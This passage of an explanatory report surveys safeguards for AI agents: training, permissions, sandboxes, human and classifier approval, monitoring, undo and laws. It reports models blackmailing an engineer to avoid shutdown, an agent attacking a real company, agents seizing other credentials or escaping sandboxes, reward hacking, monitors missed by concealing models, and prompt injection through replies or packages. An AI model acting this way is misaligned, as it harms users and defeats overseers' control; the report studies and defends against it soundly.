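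But a model does not behave equally well in every setting. In Saban's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks placed on web pages much better than attacks placed in skill files. The permissions an agent needs and the people it can harm also differ. They can differ even within a single job, for example if the supplement maker asks one agent to analyse the results of a trial, update the company's files and post the finding.

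To analyze the trial data, the agent only needs permission to read it. If it tries 20 comparisons and reports the one that worked by luck, the finding is false but has not yet hurt anyone. To update the files, the agent needs permission to write, and it harms the company if it saves a cleaned version of the data over the only original. To post the finding, it needs permission to publish, and the false finding then harms people who buy a useless product and have no say in what the agent may do.

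The agent no longer belongs to one setting, but each of its tool calls still does. For each call, the person who deploys the agent can ask whom it could hurt and whether anyone could reverse it. The answers are very different for reading a table, overwriting a file and publishing a post.

Judging each call separately would still miss how the calls combine. Once the agent has overwritten the original data, a reviewer may be unable to show that the finding is false. If the agent also posts the finding immediately, nobody has time to review it first. With the invented figures from the expected-loss comparison, 50 of 1,000 analyses would contain a harmful error. A reviewer who caught 80% of these errors before publication would miss 10. If the agent posted every finding immediately, all 50 would be published, and the reviewer could only ask for corrections.

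The combined agent is also easier to attack. Anyone can reply to its post, and a reply may contain a prompt injection. If the agent could only post, the injection might lead it to publish something embarrassing. But because it can also open and edit the company's files, a stranger's reply could lead it to publish the trial participants' medical details.

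## How agents' actions are limited, checked and undone

A harmful tool call usually has to get past several safeguards before it does lasting damage. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to delete old test copies of a website, and the agent is about to delete the live site instead. Training may have made the model less likely to delete anything it has not identified. If it tries anyway, its permissions may not cover the live site, a sandbox may prevent the command from reaching it, or a person or classifier may block the command. If the command runs, a monitor may stop the agent partway, and the files may be restored from a backup. Each safeguard works better against some of the four causes of harm (honest mistakes, overeagerness, prompt injection and misuse by the user) than against others.

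### Training

Training can stop a model from proposing harmful actions. It works mainly against overeagerness and misuse, and partly against prompt injection. It does less to prevent honest mistakes, because even a well-meaning agent will delete the live shop if it thinks the shop is a test copy.

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied when it does. The research started from a test that puts an agent in a fictional ethical dilemma, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for those models had consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations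 that this training hadn't covered, the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about AI.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, in dilemmas much like those in the test, lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. But models trained this way did not improve on separate audits of their behaviour.

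Training worked better with chats in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave careful advice. It reduced misbehaviour on the test to about 1% with one twenty-eighth as much training text as the test-like dilemmas needed, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. So chat training can carry over to agents if it teaches the model why some actions are better than others.

Two other methods carried over. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat exercises helped a little, although the model never needed the tools. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended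 behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack. Anthropic had used them on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, including the Opus 4.7 model that attacked a real company during a hacking exercise. Good behaviour in fictional dilemmas evidently did not carry over to a long technical task in which the intended method had failed.

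Flawed training tasks can also undo good training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that were broken and some that a model could cheat on. Automated monitors had flagged some flawed tasks earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

### Permissions

Permissions determine which of an agent's tool calls can take effect. They work whatever the agent's reason for acting. For example, an agent can't delete a live online shop if its credentials don't allow it to change the shop. But permissions offer little protection against misuse, because the person misusing the agent is often the one who sets them.

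Many apparent limits on agents are only written instructions to the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in programmers' instruction files for Claude Code with controls that the software can enforce. A classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but the true share is probably lower because human annotators confirmed only about a third of its matches. A permission rule can block a particular command or folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that some approval steps also exist only as instructions, so a downloaded skill file can remove them.

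Permissions that are too narrow also cause problems. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose permissions for each task. One model withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%. An agent that lacks a permission it needs may fail, or it may look for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

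Users often respond to such obstacles by giving the agent more access. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

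### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage from mistakes, overeagerness and prompt injection, and reduces how often the agent has to ask for approval. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox's boundary first if routine work keeps crossing it, so that the reviewer does not have to approve the same harmless requests repeatedly.

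A sandbox does not protect what is inside it, so if a shop owner puts the only copy of the shop's website there, the agent can still delete it. Agents also tend to need access to things outside the sandbox to do useful work. Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

After sandboxes failed in its hacking tests, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the test begins, and to check that the task has a solution. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat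 the internet it finds as simulated.

### Approval by a person

A person can check actions that still have to cross the boundary before the agent takes them. In principle, this can catch anything except misuse by that same person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, varied the check with the risk. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

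In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether such checks work. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

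The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change. This decline is called approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention because nearly every request is harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks for approval five times a day may therefore be safer than one that asks 500 times.

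People may also catch more mistakes when they approve plans instead of individual actions. In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but 39% of its plans. Many of those rejections presumably weren't about danger, but they show that people read plans. A shop owner who would approve 40 separate deletion requests without reading them might notice the live shop in a list of folders to delete.

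The testers were not working on their own projects, so the study may understate how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic's data from real use support the study's finding, but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

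### Approval by a classifier

In August, Anthropic made the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions use it by default on every plan.

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful, or the results of tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. But it also approved some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged, which raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

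The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not give permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

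An independent test produced a far worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling old jobs on a shared system. The agent took 142 actions that the researchers considered unauthorised, and 115 of them (81%) were not blocked.

The table compares the tests of Claude Code's classifier.

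| Test | Actions it should have blocked | Share it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues | 142 out-of-scope actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

Part of the difference comes from file edits. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, because programmers can normally reverse them. In the ambiguous tasks, some of these files controlled jobs and stored data, and the agent edited them directly when it couldn't find the proper tool. Claude Code allowed all 51 of these out-of-scope edits without a check. But the classifier also allowed 70% of the 91 out-of-scope actions it did check.

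The bigger difference is in what the classifier had to recognise. A clearly dangerous command looks dangerous on its own, but cancelling a job looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three coding agents on the same 128 tasks. Claude Code's classifier approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Alibaba's Qwen Code's 80% and OpenAI's Codex's 93%. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

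Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in the request, but this finding contradicts that description for most of the actions. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the classifier fails to apply a limit it has been given. The figure still counts against the classifier under Anthropic's own standard, which treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

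Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, the three classifiers' wrongful approval rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the classifiers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using a stronger model as the classifier did not reliably help.

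The result suggests that users should state limits explicitly, for example by telling the agent to delete only copies on the staging system. But the researchers took the limits they stated from the answer key, so none were missing. A shop owner who has forgotten that "shop_old" is the live site won't think to exclude it. The classifiers also did not always enforce limits they had recognised. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them.

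Classifiers can also help against prompt injection. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, 19% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when Codex ran without its reviewer, and about 6% succeeded with it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test does not show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who adapts.

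In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but asks for more independent evidence. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to run a second package before testing. The second package steals data, but the command that runs it looks routine. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

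### Monitoring

A monitor follows an agent's whole run, so it can detect a pattern that no single action would show, such as hours of attempts to leave a sandbox. After the July incidents, Anthropic deployed a monitor that blocks such attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Before that, the company had mostly reviewed a sample of its evaluation records after the evaluations had run.

Reviewing a random sample of runs is a good way to find repeated faults but a poor way to find rare ones. If only one run is bad, a company that reviews 10% of runs has a 90% chance of missing it. If 20 runs go wrong in the same way, the company has an 88% chance of catching at least one.

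A monitor that waits for a person to respond is too slow to stop the worst deletions, such as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. Monitoring can also miss deliberate concealment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer, which checks only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act entirely inside the sandbox.

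People who check finished work often miss unintentional mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. When the faulty code passed the automatic checks they had been given, the programmers fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

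The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

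### Undo

Undoing an action works regardless of what caused it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer actions that people can reverse, such as writing a draft before sending an email or moving a file to the recycle bin before deleting it. In the shop owner's case, the agent could rename the old folders and wait a week to see whether anything stops working.

A scaffold can also try out an action before making it permanent. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sandbox, reports what changed and reverses the changes if a reviewer rejects them. In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a ready-made tool. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, and the tool overwrote the project's source code with a comment. The new system's report showed the overwritten file, so the reviewer blocked the command,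 and the agent then copied the files itself. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report.

This method can't reverse effects outside the sandbox, such as a purchase or a data leak. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying the person, who has no control over it. Even a good backup helps only if someone notices the loss before the backup is deleted. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't use them to repair a data error it discovers after a year.

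### Measures for computer use

For computer use, the most valuable measure is a backup that the agent's credentials can't change. A folder synchronised between two computers is not enough, because if the agent deletes a file on one, synchronisation may delete the other copy too. The owner should also try restoring a few files, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

Narrow credentials reduce how often anyone needs the backup. The shop owner could give the agent a credential that works only on the staging system and expires that evening. Other credentials should be stored where the agent can't read them.

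### Measures for research

Researchers can use a recorded analysis plan to specify which comparison will count before anyone looks at the results. If an agent tests 20 memory measures but has named one in advance, only that one counts, so the chance of a false finding stays at 5%. The scaffold should record the plan and the time, because an agent that controls the record could run the analysis first and then write a plan that matches the results. A recorded plan does not prevent false findings based on invented data.

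Independent replication can catch invented data as well as results due to chance, if the second team collects its own data. Replication is expensive, so it makes most sense for results that would change a medical treatment or a public policy.

Physical experiments need checks before they start. Many companies that make DNA to order compare requested sequences with those of known dangerous organisms and verify the customer's identity. This check is outside the agent's control, but someone could split an order between suppliers or buy from one that does not screen. A laboratory can also require a scientist to approve each experiment. But if an agent proposes 200 experiments a week and each review takes ten minutes, the scientist needs about 33 hours a week for reviews, and approval fatigue becomes likely. The laboratory could instead let the agent run routine experiments without review, within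 fixed limits on temperature, quantity and materials, and have a scientist review the rest. Anthropic has begun working with some research laboratories to test a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices.

### Measures for social platforms

A label that identifies an account as AI would prevent the supplement maker's agent from passing as Ruth, the retired teacher. The agent could still persuade people, as the openly persuasive chatbot did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. A dishonest operator can also leave the label off.

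Rate limits slow spam and harassment, but a limit on each account does little against someone who runs a thousand accounts. The platform has to limit what each operator sends or what each recipient gets. Limiting operators requires knowing who runs each account.

If an agent's operator could be traced, victims such as Scott Shambaugh would also have someone to hold responsible. The platform could keep the operator's identity private unless there was a serious complaint. But it would first have to find out which accounts are run by agents, and asking everyone to prove their identity could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

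### Legal duties

Several laws in force in late 2026 apply to agents, although few were written for them. Since August, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to publish text on matters of public interest must also disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Neither rule requires anyone to disclose who operates an account. The Act also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, and their output, so it does little about false findings from specialised research agents.

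Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government published in January 2026, comes closest to the safeguards described above. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, make particular people accountable, and decide which actions need human approval.

Since 2019, California has prohibited using an automated account to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Ruth fits that description, but the law would not cover the attack on Shambaugh, which did neither. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has prevented people sued over harm caused by AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though victims still have to find out whom to sue.

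California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither SB 53 nor the other laws described here would have required PocketOS to keep a backup that its agent could not access.
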